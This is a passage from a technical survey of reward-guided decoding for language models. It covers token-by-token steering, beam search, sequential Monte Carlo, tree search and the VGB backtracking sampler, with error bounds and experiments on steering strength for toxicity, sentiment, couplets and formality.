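All these estimates take some extra work, either in training or during decoding. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, avoid most of it by giving the unfinished text straight to an ordinary reward model. Each candidate token z gets the score

(base model's score for z) + w × r(prefix + z)

where w is the steering strength. The reward model has learned only from complete answers, but here it scores an answer that may stop in the middle of a sentence.

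Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give partial answers any score. Partial answers don't appear in the training loss, so changing all their scores to zero, or to random numbers, would leave the loss unchanged. If they all scored zero, steering would have no effect until the last token.

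The proof shows what training permits, not what it usually produces. A neural network doesn't store a separate score for each text, and a fragment often looks much like a short answer. Rashid and colleagues' experiments suggest that the scores are far from random in practice. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward was −0.11 without steering and 1.57 with ARGS. CD-FUDGE, whose scorer is trained for prefixes, reached only 0.32 in their run.

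Their remedy is to train the reward model on partial answers too. They cut both answers in a pair to the same length and assume that the start of the preferred answer is better than the start of the other:

−log σ(r(first i tokens of preferred answer) − r(first i tokens of other answer))

The assumption is often false for a particular pair. An answer may begin well and lose because of its last sentence, yet its opening still counts as the loser. But as with FUDGE's labels, the errors can average out. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ of the difference between two prefixes' scores equals the probability that an answer beginning with the first prefix will beat one beginning with the second.

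That probability depends on how the answers in the dataset continue, not on how the base model would continue them. Rashid and colleagues consider this an advantage because the same scorer can serve any base model, whereas CD-FUDGE needs new samples for each one. But the forecast may not suit the model generating the text. They acknowledge another compromise, which is that the steered probabilities don't match any single distribution over whole texts. The scorer implies a separate ideal distribution for each prefix length, and the steered probabilities are ratios between these distributions.

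Training on partial texts helped with the summaries. In the fairest comparison, where both methods always pick the top-scoring token, the version trained on partial texts reached an average reward of 2.06, against 1.57 for ARGS. On chatbot dialogue, both averaged −0.97, compared with −1.42 without steering. Scoring fragments with a full-text reward model is risky in principle, but of these two tasks, it lowered the reward only on summarization.

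### Predicting success or checking the steps

In mathematical reasoning, a value model and a process reward model can give the same partial solution conflicting scores, because only the value model estimates whether it will lead to a correct final answer.

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One partial solution reads "1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10". Another reads "The numbers form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101". Every step in both is correct, so a process reward model should score both highly. But the first solution still needs 96 additions. If the base model gets 2% of additions wrong and never corrects the errors, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.98⁹⁶, or about 14%. The second solution needs only one multiplication, so its value is much higher.

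The scores can also differ in the other direction. A solution with a mistake fails the step check but keeps a high value if the base model usually corrects such mistakes. A model that guesses the right answer from a bad argument also scores well on a measure of final success.

Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model finishes the solution, but a value does, since a more reliable model might add up the 96 numbers correctly. The steering formulas also require a value, because multiplying token probabilities by a score for correctness so far doesn't give Bayes' rule. A step check is more useful when the reasoning itself has to be sound. If developers label each step by sampling completions and counting the right answers, the model they train is a value model, even if they call it a process reward model.

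### Reweighting every token

The steering formula translates directly into a procedure. In the pseudocode below, V stands for whichever score the method uses.

```
repeat until the text ends:
    take the base model's k most likely next tokens
    for each token z:
        weight(z) = p(z) × exp(λ × V(prefix + z))
    draw one token in proportion to the weights
    add it to the prefix
```

FUDGE replaces the exponential with the chance of success, and GenARM replaces it with π_r(z) to the power 1/β. The greedy version of ARGS takes the candidate with the highest score instead of drawing at random. Khanov and colleagues tried 10 and 40 candidates and found little difference.

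This procedure can raise the probability of a token that the base model rarely writes, so a mistaken score at any step can lead to an odd continuation. It also chooses each token before generating the rest of the phrase.

### Blockwise selection

Mudgal and colleagues' alternative lets the base model write several tokens without interference and then chooses between the results.

```
repeat until the chosen block ends the text:
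    sample K continuations of M tokens from the base model
    score each one with V(prefix + continuation)
    add the highest-scoring continuation to the prefix
```

K, the number of candidates, and M, the block length, control the strength of this procedure, which has no λ. If M is as long as the whole text, the procedure is best-of-K. For shorter blocks, Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound of log K − (K − 1)/K per block on the KL divergence from the base model. With K = 4 the bound is about 0.64, so choosing once among four complete texts of 128 tokens gives a divergence of at most 0.64. Choosing after every 32 tokens raises the bound fourfold, to about 2.5, although the base model generates the same number of tokens.

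The scorer can only choose among passages that the base model wrote by itself, so it can't force an unlikely word into the middle of a sentence. The program doesn't need token probabilities, only a service that can continue a given text.

### Beam search

Blockwise selection keeps one partial text after each choice, while beam search keeps several and can add a forecast to the probabilities it uses to rank them.

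```
start with the prompt as the only partial text
repeat until the texts end:
    extend each partial text with several possible next steps
    score each result: log p(text) + λ × R(text)
    keep the B highest-scoring texts
return the finished text with the highest score
```

A step can be a token, a sentence or a line of a mathematical solution, and the beam width B is the number of candidates kept at each step. Tu and colleagues search over tokens, using the base model's probabilities to choose 2B candidates. When the sentence must contain certain words, they add the tokens of those words to the candidates, since the base model might give them low probabilities.

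The score should include only the latest forecast, because each new forecast replaces the one before it. Adding them all would count the same prospects many times. Tu and colleagues add up a forecast for every token in their derivation, but their final procedure correctly counts only the most recent one.

Beam search tries to find the highest-scoring text, whereas reweighting draws texts at random from a steered distribution. Repeating a beam search gives the same result unless the next steps are sampled.

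### Resampling a population

Sequential Monte Carlo uses weighted random sampling to choose which partial texts to keep. Zhao and colleagues' version draws each token from a proposal distribution q, which can be the base model or a steered version of it. ψ is the twist function, and φ is the true score of a finished text.

```
start with K copies of the prompt
repeat for each token position:
    for each copy:
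        draw a token from q and add it
        weight = (p(token) / q(token)) × (ψ(new text) / ψ(old text))
        at the last position, use φ(new text) instead of ψ(new text)
    unless this is the last position:
        draw K texts from the copies, with replacement,
        in proportion to their weights
return one finished text, drawn in proportion to the final weights
```

Suppose the base model is the proposal and continues four copies of "Do you" with "want" twice and "prefer" twice. Each "want" text again has a weight of 0.62, and each "prefer" text has a weight of 1.54. Each of the four places in the next population goes to a "prefer" text with a probability of 3.08 / 4.32, or 71%, so "prefer" texts fill about 2.9 places on average. A beam search with a width of two that ranked by these weights would drop "want" entirely.

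Weighting at the last position corrects some of the twist function's errors. If the function overestimated a text's score, the lower true score φ reduces the text's final weight accordingly. Zhao and colleagues show that estimates of the target distribution's normalizing constant (the total that makes its probabilities add up to one) are unbiased however bad the twists are. A single text drawn from a small population still follows the target distribution only approximately, and with poor twists the program needs many more copies.

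### Tree search

The procedures described so far evaluate each candidate once, then keep or drop it. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations before choosing each token, searching further along those that look promising. Liu and colleagues combine it with the critic from PPO.

```
for each token to write:
    repeat S times:
        select:   starting at the current prefix, keep choosing the token
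                  with the highest
                      Q + c × p(token) × √N(parent) / (1 + N(child))
                  until you reach an unexplored text
        expand:   add its k most likely next tokens as new branches
        evaluate: score the text with the critic,
                  or with the true reward if it has ended
        backup:   update the average values and visit counts
                  along the path back to the current prefix
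    choose the next token according to how often the search visited it
```

Q is the current estimate of a token's value, N counts visits and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited "want" once and "prefer" twice, with estimated values of 0.2 and 0.5. The count for "Do you" is 4, because it includes the initial evaluation. "Want" scores 0.2 + 0.60 × 2/2 = 0.80, and "prefer" scores 0.5 + 0.39 × 2/3 = 0.76. The search therefore tries "want" again, because it is more likely and less explored than "prefer". If the value of "want" stays at 0.2, its score then drops to 0.65 and the search goes back to "prefer".

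Liu and colleagues start each unvisited token at its parent's value instead of the usual zero, which would give "require" 0.324 in the example. They had to make this change because a PPO critic's values can be in the tens. If the first token the search tries has a value of 20, the search may never visit another token that starts at zero, and it then turns into greedy decoding.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model has to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive way. The trained model's most likely next word is "bad", which leads to a negative sentence. After looking a few tokens ahead, the search visits "person" most often and writes that. To save time, the search relies on the critic's estimates instead of completing whole texts. It can abandon a branch while exploring, but unlike a procedure with backtracking, it never deletes a word it has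 written.

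## What theory says when the forecast is wrong

All trained scorers are imperfect, and Rohatgi and colleagues worked out how small scoring errors affect the finished text. These errors can build up as the text gets longer, at a rate that depends on the decoding procedure, and some procedures can correct them.

### A small error at every step

The first example uses an alphabet of three letters, A, B and C. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and a text meets the target if it contains no C. Correct steering therefore never produces C and produces A and B equally often.

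If no C has appeared and n letters remain, the base model's chance of meeting the target is (2/3)ⁿ, whether the last letter was A or B. Suppose the scorer overstates this chance by 10% after every A and is otherwise exact. Steering then chooses A with probability 1.1 / 2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

In a text of 400 letters, the steered model writes about 210 As on average, when the correct average is 200. The standard deviation between correctly sampled texts is 10, so the shift is about one standard deviation, which is too small to detect from a single text. In a text of 10,000 letters, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is 50, so the shift is nearly five standard deviations, and almost every steered text has more As than 99% of correctly sampled ones. Longer texts make the error easier to detect because the shift grows in proportion to the length, while the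 standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

Every one of these texts meets the target, since none contains a C, but the texts appear in the wrong proportions. At 10,000 letters, any particular text with equal numbers of As and Bs is about 85,000 times less likely than it should be. That does no harm to someone who needs just one text without a C, but it matters to someone who chose steering to keep the base model's variety.

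### How bad it can get

Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far the steered model is from correct sampling by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the 400-letter example, correct sampling produces at least 205 As about 33% of the time and the steered model does so about 69% of the time, so the distance is about 0.37. At 10,000 letters it is about 0.98, and the maximum is one.

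They also prove an upper limit for token-by-token steering in general. If the scorer never over- or understates a prefix's true value by more than a factor of κ, the distance for a text of H tokens is at most

H × √(2 log κ)

For a 10% error this comes to 0.44 per token. After three tokens the limit is above one, so it no longer rules anything out. A similar argument limits the KL divergence from the correct distribution to 2 log κ per token, or 0.19 for a 10% error. In the three-letter example, the divergence is only about 0.001 per token. The limits cover the worst scorer the assumption allows, so a typical scorer with errors of the same size may do much less damage.

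### Errors that do not build up

Steering with a perfect scorer is exact for whole texts because each forecast equals the average forecast one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The scorer's forecasts in the three-letter example don't have this property. After an A, the forecast is 1.10 times the true value, but the average forecast one letter later is 1.05 times. As a result, rescaling the probabilities at each step leaves a small error.

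A scorer that satisfies the rule is the exact scorer for some target, though perhaps not the intended one, and steering with it samples correctly from that target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the intended distribution is then at most √(2 log κ), regardless of the text's length. With a 10% error (κ = 1.1), the limit is 0.44 whether the text has ten tokens or 10,000.

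One way to get such a scorer is to train a second language model and score each token by the second model's probability for it divided by the base model's. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these scores gives the second model's probabilities, which belong to a single distribution over whole texts. (GenARM's per-token scores generally break the rule because GenARM doesn't divide by the base model's probabilities.) Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why other researchers had found implicit scorers of this kind better at guiding individual tokens, although they may be harder to learn.

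A scorer trained only on the outcomes of finished texts won't necessarily follow the rule. Training each forecast on the next one, as CD-Q does, should bring the scorer closer to following it, but can't guarantee that it will.

### Right, but one token late

In the second example, the scorer's forecasts are correct but always one token out of date. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the fraction of 1s in the text. The steering strength equals the number of tokens, so each extra 1 multiplies a text's probability by e, about 2.7. With correct steering, the model writes a 1 with probability e / (1 + e), about 73%.

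The late scorer gives each prefix the value it had before its last token was added. When the program compares adding a 0 with adding a 1, the earlier text is the same, so both candidates get the same score. Equal scores cancel when the program rescales the probabilities, so the base model's 50% doesn't change. Raising the steering strength wouldn't help, because the scores would still be equal.

No forecast in this example is wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, yet steering has no effect. The next scores are all lower after a 0 than after a 1, but by then the program has already chosen the token and can only add another.

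A beam search of width two would get around this particular delay by keeping both the 0 and the 1 until the scores reflected which was worse, then dropping that one.

### Beam search with a perfect scorer

Beam search can fail for a different reason, even when every forecast is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues' example works for any even length. With 20 random binary digits, the rewards are:

| Text | Reward |
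|---|---|
| Starts with 0 and ends with ten 0s | 1 |
| Starts with 0 and ends any other way | 0 |
| Starts with 1 | 1/512 |

After a first digit of 0, the base model has one chance in 1,024 of writing ten 0s at the end, so the expected reward is 1/1,024. After a first digit of 1, the expected reward is 1/512. For the first ten digits, every prefix that starts with 1 scores twice as high as every prefix that starts with 0. By the tenth digit, 512 different prefixes start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width 512 or less. By then the search has dropped every text that could earn the full reward, so it ends with a reward of 1/512.

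A program could instead sample texts in proportion to their original probability times their reward. It would start with 0 a third of the time, and steering would then make it write the ten 0s. Its average reward would be about 1/3, or 170 times what beam search gets. If the length doubled to 40 digits, beam search would need a beam width of more than 524,288.

The expected reward is a poor guide here because it leaves out later steering. Soft values include later steering, but they solve the problem only at high strength. In a second version of the example, texts that start with 1 get a reward of 1/2. With soft values for a strength of about 12.5, sampling gets 0.67 on average, while beam search again drops every text that starts with 0 and gets 0.5. Above a strength of about 14, starting with 0 has the higher soft value, and even greedy decoding gets the full reward.

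These cases are constructed, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that beam search does better than sampling in others. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a more ordinary failure, in which a beam search ranked partial solutions to a maths problem by whether each step was correct. The search kept expanding a recurrence, correctly each time, and never reached the argument about primes and divisibility that the solution needed.

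### Letting the program delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, extends token-by-token steering by letting the program delete the last token at each step instead of adding another. In the pseudocode, V is the chance of success for a yes-or-no target, or the average of exp(λ × reward) for a numerical one.

```
start with the prompt
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    with probability 1/2, leave the text as it is
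    otherwise make one of these moves, in proportion to its weight:
        add token z:             p(z) × V(prefix + z)
        delete the last token:   V(prefix)
if the text is complete, return it; otherwise start again
```

The program can't delete any of the prompt, and once the text is complete it can only delete or wait.

With a perfect scorer, the weight for deleting a letter equals the total weight for adding one, so each move is equally likely to delete or add. With the faulty scorer from the three-letter example, a move from an A deletes it 51.2% of the time, while a move from a B deletes it 48.8% of the time. The program still adds too many As, but it also deletes them more often.

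The two effects balance exactly, whatever the scorer's errors. Each prefix is linked to every text that extends it by one token, and the strength of the link is the longer text's original probability times its score. In the long run, the program crosses each link equally often in both directions, so it visits each text in proportion to the total strength of that text's links. A complete text has only one link, to the text without its last token, so the program visits it in proportion to its original probability times its final score. If the final scores are correct, so are the proportions of finished texts. The intermediate scores affect only how long the program takes to reach those proportions.

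VGB generalizes a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989, which uses approximate counts of a problem's solutions to sample them at random. An earlier backtracking method for language models needed several parameters set by hand to decide when to delete text, whereas VGB uses the scorer to set the probability of deletion.

### The guarantee and its price

The main theorem assumes that the program knows the true score of every finished text and that each intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. The finished texts then come within any chosen total variation distance δ of the correct distribution if the number of steps is about

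H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

leaving out constants and smaller factors. An error in the scorer now costs time instead of accuracy. The factor (1 + ε)⁴ is about 1.5 for errors of 10% and 16 for scores that may be wrong by a factor of two.

The number of steps VGB needs grows with H², where H is the answer's length in tokens. For a 1,000-token answer, H² is a million, whereas ordinary steering takes 1,000 steps. VGB makes slow progress because it moves backwards about as often as forwards, and it may stop in the middle of a text. Allowing for restarts raises the total to roughly H³, but making VGB stay longer at complete texts brings it back to H². Rohatgi and colleagues think H² may be a fundamental barrier for algorithms like VGB. It is still far below the exponential number of steps that rejection sampling needs.

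A second theorem drops the requirement to know the true final score. It also allows large errors on some texts, as long as the ratio of estimated to true value and its inverse both average less than 1 + ε over texts from the target distribution. The resulting guarantee is weaker. For 100-token texts with ε = 0.1, it guarantees that texts making up 90% of the target distribution get at least 1/58,000 of their correct probability. This fraction shrinks only in proportion to length, whereas token-by-token steering in the three-letter example makes half of the correct texts exponentially rare. The number of steps in this theorem grows with the fifth power of the length, which Rohatgi and colleagues say they did not try to improve.

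### Tests on brackets

The tested version of VGB stops as soon as it completes a text. This saves time, but it can bias the output, so the theorems don't strictly apply to the results.

For one test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced bracket strings such as "[()]". Square brackets were four times as common as round ones in the training data. Given an opening of 16 round brackets, the model completed it correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained a scorer on 10,000 of the model's completions of that opening and drew 3,000 samples with each method.

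| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token steering | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Blockwise selection, best of 4 single tokens | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Blockwise selection, best of 8 single tokens | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always choosing the best of eight tokens was more accurate than VGB and took about a third as many steps, but it kept writing the same few answers. A version that chose among blocks at random, in proportion to their scores, found 140 different correct completions, slightly more than VGB, but was right only 64.5% of the time. None of the alternatives beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. The momentum version of VGB, which is less likely to switch between adding and deleting, needed a fifth as many steps for similar results.

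A second test on 12 openings checked whether the correct completions appeared in the right proportions. All methods could now use the true check at the end, and the error was the difference in where opening brackets appeared. VGB had a lower error than token-by-token steering on every opening, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum version did only about as well as token-by-token steering.

Rejection sampling has no such error. VGB took fewer steps than rejection sampling on 10 of the 12 openings, saving up to 56%, but more on the other two. At this length, rejection sampling, the simplest exact method, was still competitive even though the base model succeeded no more than 10% of the time.

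### Tests on code and ordinary text

In another test, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote one-line test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. Rohatgi and colleagues compared the valid test cases from each method with the base model's valid ones. VGB's list lengths were closer to the base model's, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for token-by-token steering, a difference of about two standard errors.

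Token-by-token steering came slightly closer on the types of object in the lists, and slightly more of VGB's lists were distinct (37.4% against 37.0%), but both differences were within the margin of error. When the scorer could not see the true result, VGB produced valid test cases more often, but only if the scorer used an average of the base model's internal states over the whole answer rather than the state at the last token alone.

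The same model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed on its own in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks any token that contains an "e". This can leave the model stuck in the middle of a word or thought, and in one of its sentences someone bought "two hamburgars". VGB used the same check, without training a scorer, but could go back and change the words that led to the problem. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, generally rated VGB's sentences as more coherent. In a 16-token version of the test, the blocking method once needed 148,251 steps to finish a sentence, because nearly all the words the base model was likely to write next contained an "e".

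### Faster and broader versions

Deleting and rewriting one text is slow partly because each step has to wait for the one before it. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved that sequential Monte Carlo can also tolerate scorer errors, and it can extend its partial texts in parallel. If it keeps N partial texts, the total variation distance is at most

H × √(C × (D + 1) / N)

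where C is the largest factor by which correct steering raises any token's probability and D measures the scorer's error. The error measure is an average, so a few bad scores need not ruin the guarantee.

With enough hardware, the running time grows with H instead of H². But the number of partial texts can be enormous. For 100 tokens, C = 2 and a perfect scorer, the formula gives two million partial texts for a guaranteed distance of 0.1. Part of the reason is that the standard algorithm needs a growing number of partial texts even with a perfect scorer, when careful sampling of a single text would be exact. Golowich and colleagues give a modified version that avoids this. They also prove that with an imperfect scorer, any such method that doesn't look ahead before choosing needs more partial texts as the length grows, though the number may grow very slowly.

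*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a broader process that can return to earlier states. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts VGB to models that generate continuous data by gradually removing noise, where the program adds noise back instead of deleting tokens. In a test with a badly flawed scorer, the distance from the target distribution fell from 2.78 after 512 finished samples to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 that an exact scorer achieved. Methods that kept a limited population stayed distorted. As with text, the scorer's errors slowed the program but didn't change the distribution it converged to, and stronger steering took longer.

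### From the proofs to large models

A proof by example shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. The three-letter scorer favours A at every step, whereas a real scorer's errors may partly cancel, and most of the tests above used texts of 32 tokens or fewer. The positive theorems are limited too, because they assume that the scorer meets certain conditions, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

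Suppose the only acceptable text is one particular string of 40 binary digits, like a password. A scorer that returns zero for the first 20 digits is off by at most one in a million there, since the true chance of success is that small. Its squared error is negligible, but it gives no help in finding the first half, so a program would have to guess among about a million possibilities. Rohatgi and colleagues prove similar results for scorers with a low average error on the base model's own texts. The texts that steering is meant to find can be so rare in that sample that large errors on them barely affect the average. Most scorers learn from this kind of sample, so a low validation loss doesn't show that the guarantees apply.

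Golowich and colleagues tested whether their theory predicts results on real models. It did when a model given one prompt had to produce the same distribution of text as it would with another. The larger the scorer's error, the further sequential Monte Carlo landed from the correct distribution. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 partial solutions beat best-of-32 on most problems, but more accurate scorers did not lead to more correct answers, and often went with fewer. They conclude that explaining such results may require something beyond the theory of sampling.

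VGB's main guarantee is only that it samples from the target defined by the final score, so it does not protect against errors in that score. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* includes a case in which the most common answer among the base model's samples was correct. The scorer gave higher scores to solutions that confused a dictionary's guide words, the words printed at the top of each page, with words related in meaning. Steering by these scores moved the samples towards those solutions and changed the answer from correct to wrong.

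## Experiments on steering strength: control gained and quality lost

Stronger steering gives the scorer's forecasts more weight relative to the base model's probabilities, even when the forecasts are wrong. To find out when this helps, researchers run the same task at several strengths and measure how often the text meets the target and how well it reads.

### What more strength does to one word

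In the translation example, the chances of a formal sentence after "want", "prefer" and "require" are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies each word's original probability by the chance for that word. One way to steer harder is to first raise each chance to the power of the steering strength, which is the same as multiplying its logarithm by that strength.

| Power | "want" | "prefer" | "require" | Formal sentences | KL divergence | Perplexity of this word |
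|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 60% | 39% | 1% | 32% | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 37% | 60% | 3% | 40% | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8% | 80% | 12% | 52% | 0.71 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 26% | 74% | 80% | 3.07 | 38 |

The column for formal sentences assumes that the base model writes the rest without steering, and the perplexity uses the base model's own probabilities.

At a power of 3, the probability of "prefer" rises most, and the base model often writes that word anyway. At a power of 8, "require" becomes more likely than "prefer". It is 1.8 times as likely to lead to a formal sentence, and 1.8⁸ is about 110, which outweighs the base model's 39-to-1 odds in favor of "prefer". The KL divergence also rises more for each percentage point of formal sentences gained. Going from no steering to a power of 3 adds 20 points and raises the divergence by 0.71, while going from 3 to 8 adds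 another 27 points and raises it by another 2.4.

A power of 3 gives each word the probability it would have if the base model finished the sentence three times from that word and all three versions were formal. This favours words that nearly guarantee a formal sentence over words that are typical of formal sentences, which is why Yang and Klein would not multiply their predictor's output by a constant.

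### Where the damage comes from

"Require" happens to be a good word here. But a base model also gives low probabilities to words that are ungrammatical or make no sense, and a scorer that learned only to recognize formality may not penalize them. Strong steering can promote these words as well as suitable ones like "require".

A scorer can also be wrong because the text differs from its training data. Strong steering makes this more likely, since it produces openings that the base model would rarely write. Picking the highest-scoring continuation adds another bias, because overrated continuations are picked more often. Suppose eight continuations are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The one picked is then overrated by 0.14 on average, or by 0.22 if there are 50 continuations.

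Sometimes the target itself conflicts with fluency, at least as measured by perplexity. In the table, perplexity rises from 2.1 to 2.4 even under Bayes' rule with exact forecasts. Formal sentences are less probable under this base model, so improving the scorer would not remove that increase.

Lost diversity is harder to spot because each text may read well by itself. At a power of 3, four sentences in five continue with "prefer". This matters to someone who wants ten translations to choose from, but hardly to someone who wants only one.

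### Couplets, topics and formality at a single strength

Yang and Klein's couplet test shows how much quality is lost when the target is difficult, even without extra steering strength. The model had to complete couplets from 154 opening lines by Shakespeare, and a rule-based checker tested for correct metre, a rhyme and the end of a sentence. Grammaticality is the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that the lines are grammatical.

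| Method | Correct | Perplexity | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0% | 44 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 with further training | 21% | 56 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0% | 61 | 0.54 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 71 | 0.44 |
| Shakespeare | 45% | 334 | 0.29 |

FUDGE raised the success rate by 44 percentage points, while perplexity rose by more than half. PPLM also raised perplexity, but did not improve the success rate. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, probably because this information is hard to extract from the GPT-2 layer they use as input.

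Shakespeare's scores show that these measures reveal little about verse. The checker failed more than half of his lines because of archaic pronunciations, loose rhymes, syllables dropped to fit the metre and words missing from its dictionary. The language model and the grammar classifier were both trained on more modern English, so some of FUDGE's rise in perplexity may reflect unusual but acceptable verse. FUDGE's mean perplexity of 71 is also unreliable, since the standard deviation was 89.

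When the goal was to write about a given topic, human ratings were a better test of fluency than perplexity. Yang and Klein had three people judge each of 420 pairs of passages per comparison. The readers marked 78% of FUDGE's passages as on topic, against 16% for unsteered GPT-2, and rated FUDGE's passages slightly more fluent (4.30 against 4.11 out of 5). FUDGE's perplexity was worse, however, at 40.7 against 37.1 for the unsteered model.

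GPT-2 with further training had the lowest perplexity, 24.9, yet readers rated it below FUDGE (3.95 against 4.22). It often repeated the topic words, which perplexity doesn't penalize. The repetition did lower its scores on two other measures. Its grammaticality was 0.74, against 0.81 for the unsteered model, and its distinctness, the number of different words divided by the total, was 0.29 against 0.35. But distinctness isn't a reliable measure of quality either, because random words would score very well on it.

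FUDGE did have a strength setting in this task, although Yang and Klein derived it from probabilities. They assumed that an on-topic passage needs four words chosen at random from the topic list. In effect, this adds up the log-probabilities of all the listed words and multiplies the total by four divided by the length of the list. They chose four using a separate fantasy topic, and a larger number would have made the steering stronger.

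Steering a translation can make it lose the meaning of the original sentence. FUDGE raised the average formality score of Spanish-to-English translations from 0.45 to 0.51, and their overlap with reference translations, measured by BLEU, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. For comparison, Yang and Klein used a second model to rewrite each finished translation, which raised formality to 0.96 but lowered the BLEU score to 7.9. A fluency measure alone could miss that failure, since a sentence can be formal and fluent but have the wrong meaning.

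### Turning up the strength on toxicity and sentiment

Early work on steering often reported results at one strength per task, but *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) tested a wide range. Its method, RAD, steers with a small version of GPT-2 trained to score partial texts. To reduce toxicity, Deng and Raffel trained this scorer on two million comments that people had rated. They labelled prefixes as FUDGE does but gave more weight to errors on longer ones.

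For each of the base model's k most likely tokens, RAD adds β times the token's score to its logit. β is the steering strength, and scores run from 0 to 1. At β = 10, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7. At β = 300, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies them by about 20.

Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, then scored their toxicity with Perspective, an online service. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

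| Strength β | Toxic, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Toxic, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 6.9% | 16.9 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 13.1 | 1.1% | 17.6 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.4% | 19.0 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 15.9 | 0.1% | 23.6 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.1% | 32.8 |

Without steering, 25.7% of prompts had a toxic continuation and perplexity was 11.3. With 20 candidates, a strength of 50 removed nearly all toxicity and raised perplexity slightly. Raising the strength from 100 to 300 reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by only 0.4 percentage points but increased perplexity by almost half. Diversity, measured as the number of distinct word pairs relative to length, was 0.81 at strengths from 10 to 100 and fell to 0.76 at 300.

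Using 50 candidate tokens instead of 20 hardly reduced toxicity at any steering strength, but it always raised perplexity, by far the most at β = 300, as one would expect if strong steering harms fluency by promoting unlikely tokens. Excluding those tokens protected fluency better than reducing the strength. With 20 candidates and β = 200, the text was less toxic and had lower perplexity than with 50 candidates and β = 10.

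For sentiment, unlike toxicity, the control gained by considering more candidates roughly offset the quality lost. When GPT-2 continued negative openings on its own, none of its continuations counted as positive. With 20 candidates, RAD made 20% of them positive at β = 10 and 53% at β = 60, where perplexity reached 25.1. With 50 candidates, it achieved almost the same result at half the strength (52% at a perplexity of 25.0). Avoiding toxicity usually takes only one harmless alternative, and the top 20 tokens nearly always include one, but continuing a negative opening positively may need a less obvious word. Neutral openings were much easier, and 86% of their continuations were positive at β = 10 with 20 candidates.

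Deng and Raffel compared RAD with two earlier methods that steer with small language models instead of a prefix scorer. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) proposed favouring tokens to which an "expert" model assigns high probability and an "anti-expert" assigns low probability. To reduce toxicity, the expert would be trained on harmless text and the anti-expert on toxic text. GeDi also compares two opposed models, to calculate the probability of the desired attribute.

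| Method | Prompts with toxic text | Perplexity | Negative openings turned positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 5.5% | 60.0 | 27% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 2.1% | 32.4 | 36% | 25.8 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | 2.6% | 12.7 | 44% | 16.7 |
| PPO (changes the weights) | 4.4% | 14.3 | 43% | 15.2 |

RAD had a clear advantage over GeDi and DExperts, but probably a smaller one than the perplexities suggest. GeDi and DExperts are each reported at only one setting, and switching between 20 and 50 candidates was enough to change RAD's perplexity by more than four points. The toxicity comparison with PPO is even less reliable, because the PPO figure comes from an earlier paper and Perspective's scoring changes over time.

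In the sentiment experiments, RAD's scorer and the classifier that judged the results were trained on the same collection of film reviews, so they might well misjudge the same texts. PPO was tied even more closely to the classifier because it was trained directly on the classifier's output.

Strong steering also reduced the quality of text from larger base models. Deng and Raffel used the same toxicity scorer on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For all four sizes, perplexity rose from between 10 and 13 without steering to between 28 and 30 at β = 500. For the largest model, the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

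RAD also worked less well on LLaMA. At β = 100, 8.1% of prompts still had a toxic continuation with the largest LLaMA model, compared with 0.5% with GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that LLaMA's different way of splitting text into tokens distorted the scores, because the scorer received pieces of text unlike those it had trained on. They recommend using a scorer from the same model family as the base model.

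### Choosing among more candidates

Blockwise selection, where K sets the strength, can't raise a rare word's probability nearly as much. If it chose single tokens with a perfect scorer, it would write "require" whenever that word appeared among the K samples. With K = 8 this happens 7.7% of the time, compared with 74% for a power of 8. Reaching 74% would take more than 130 samples.

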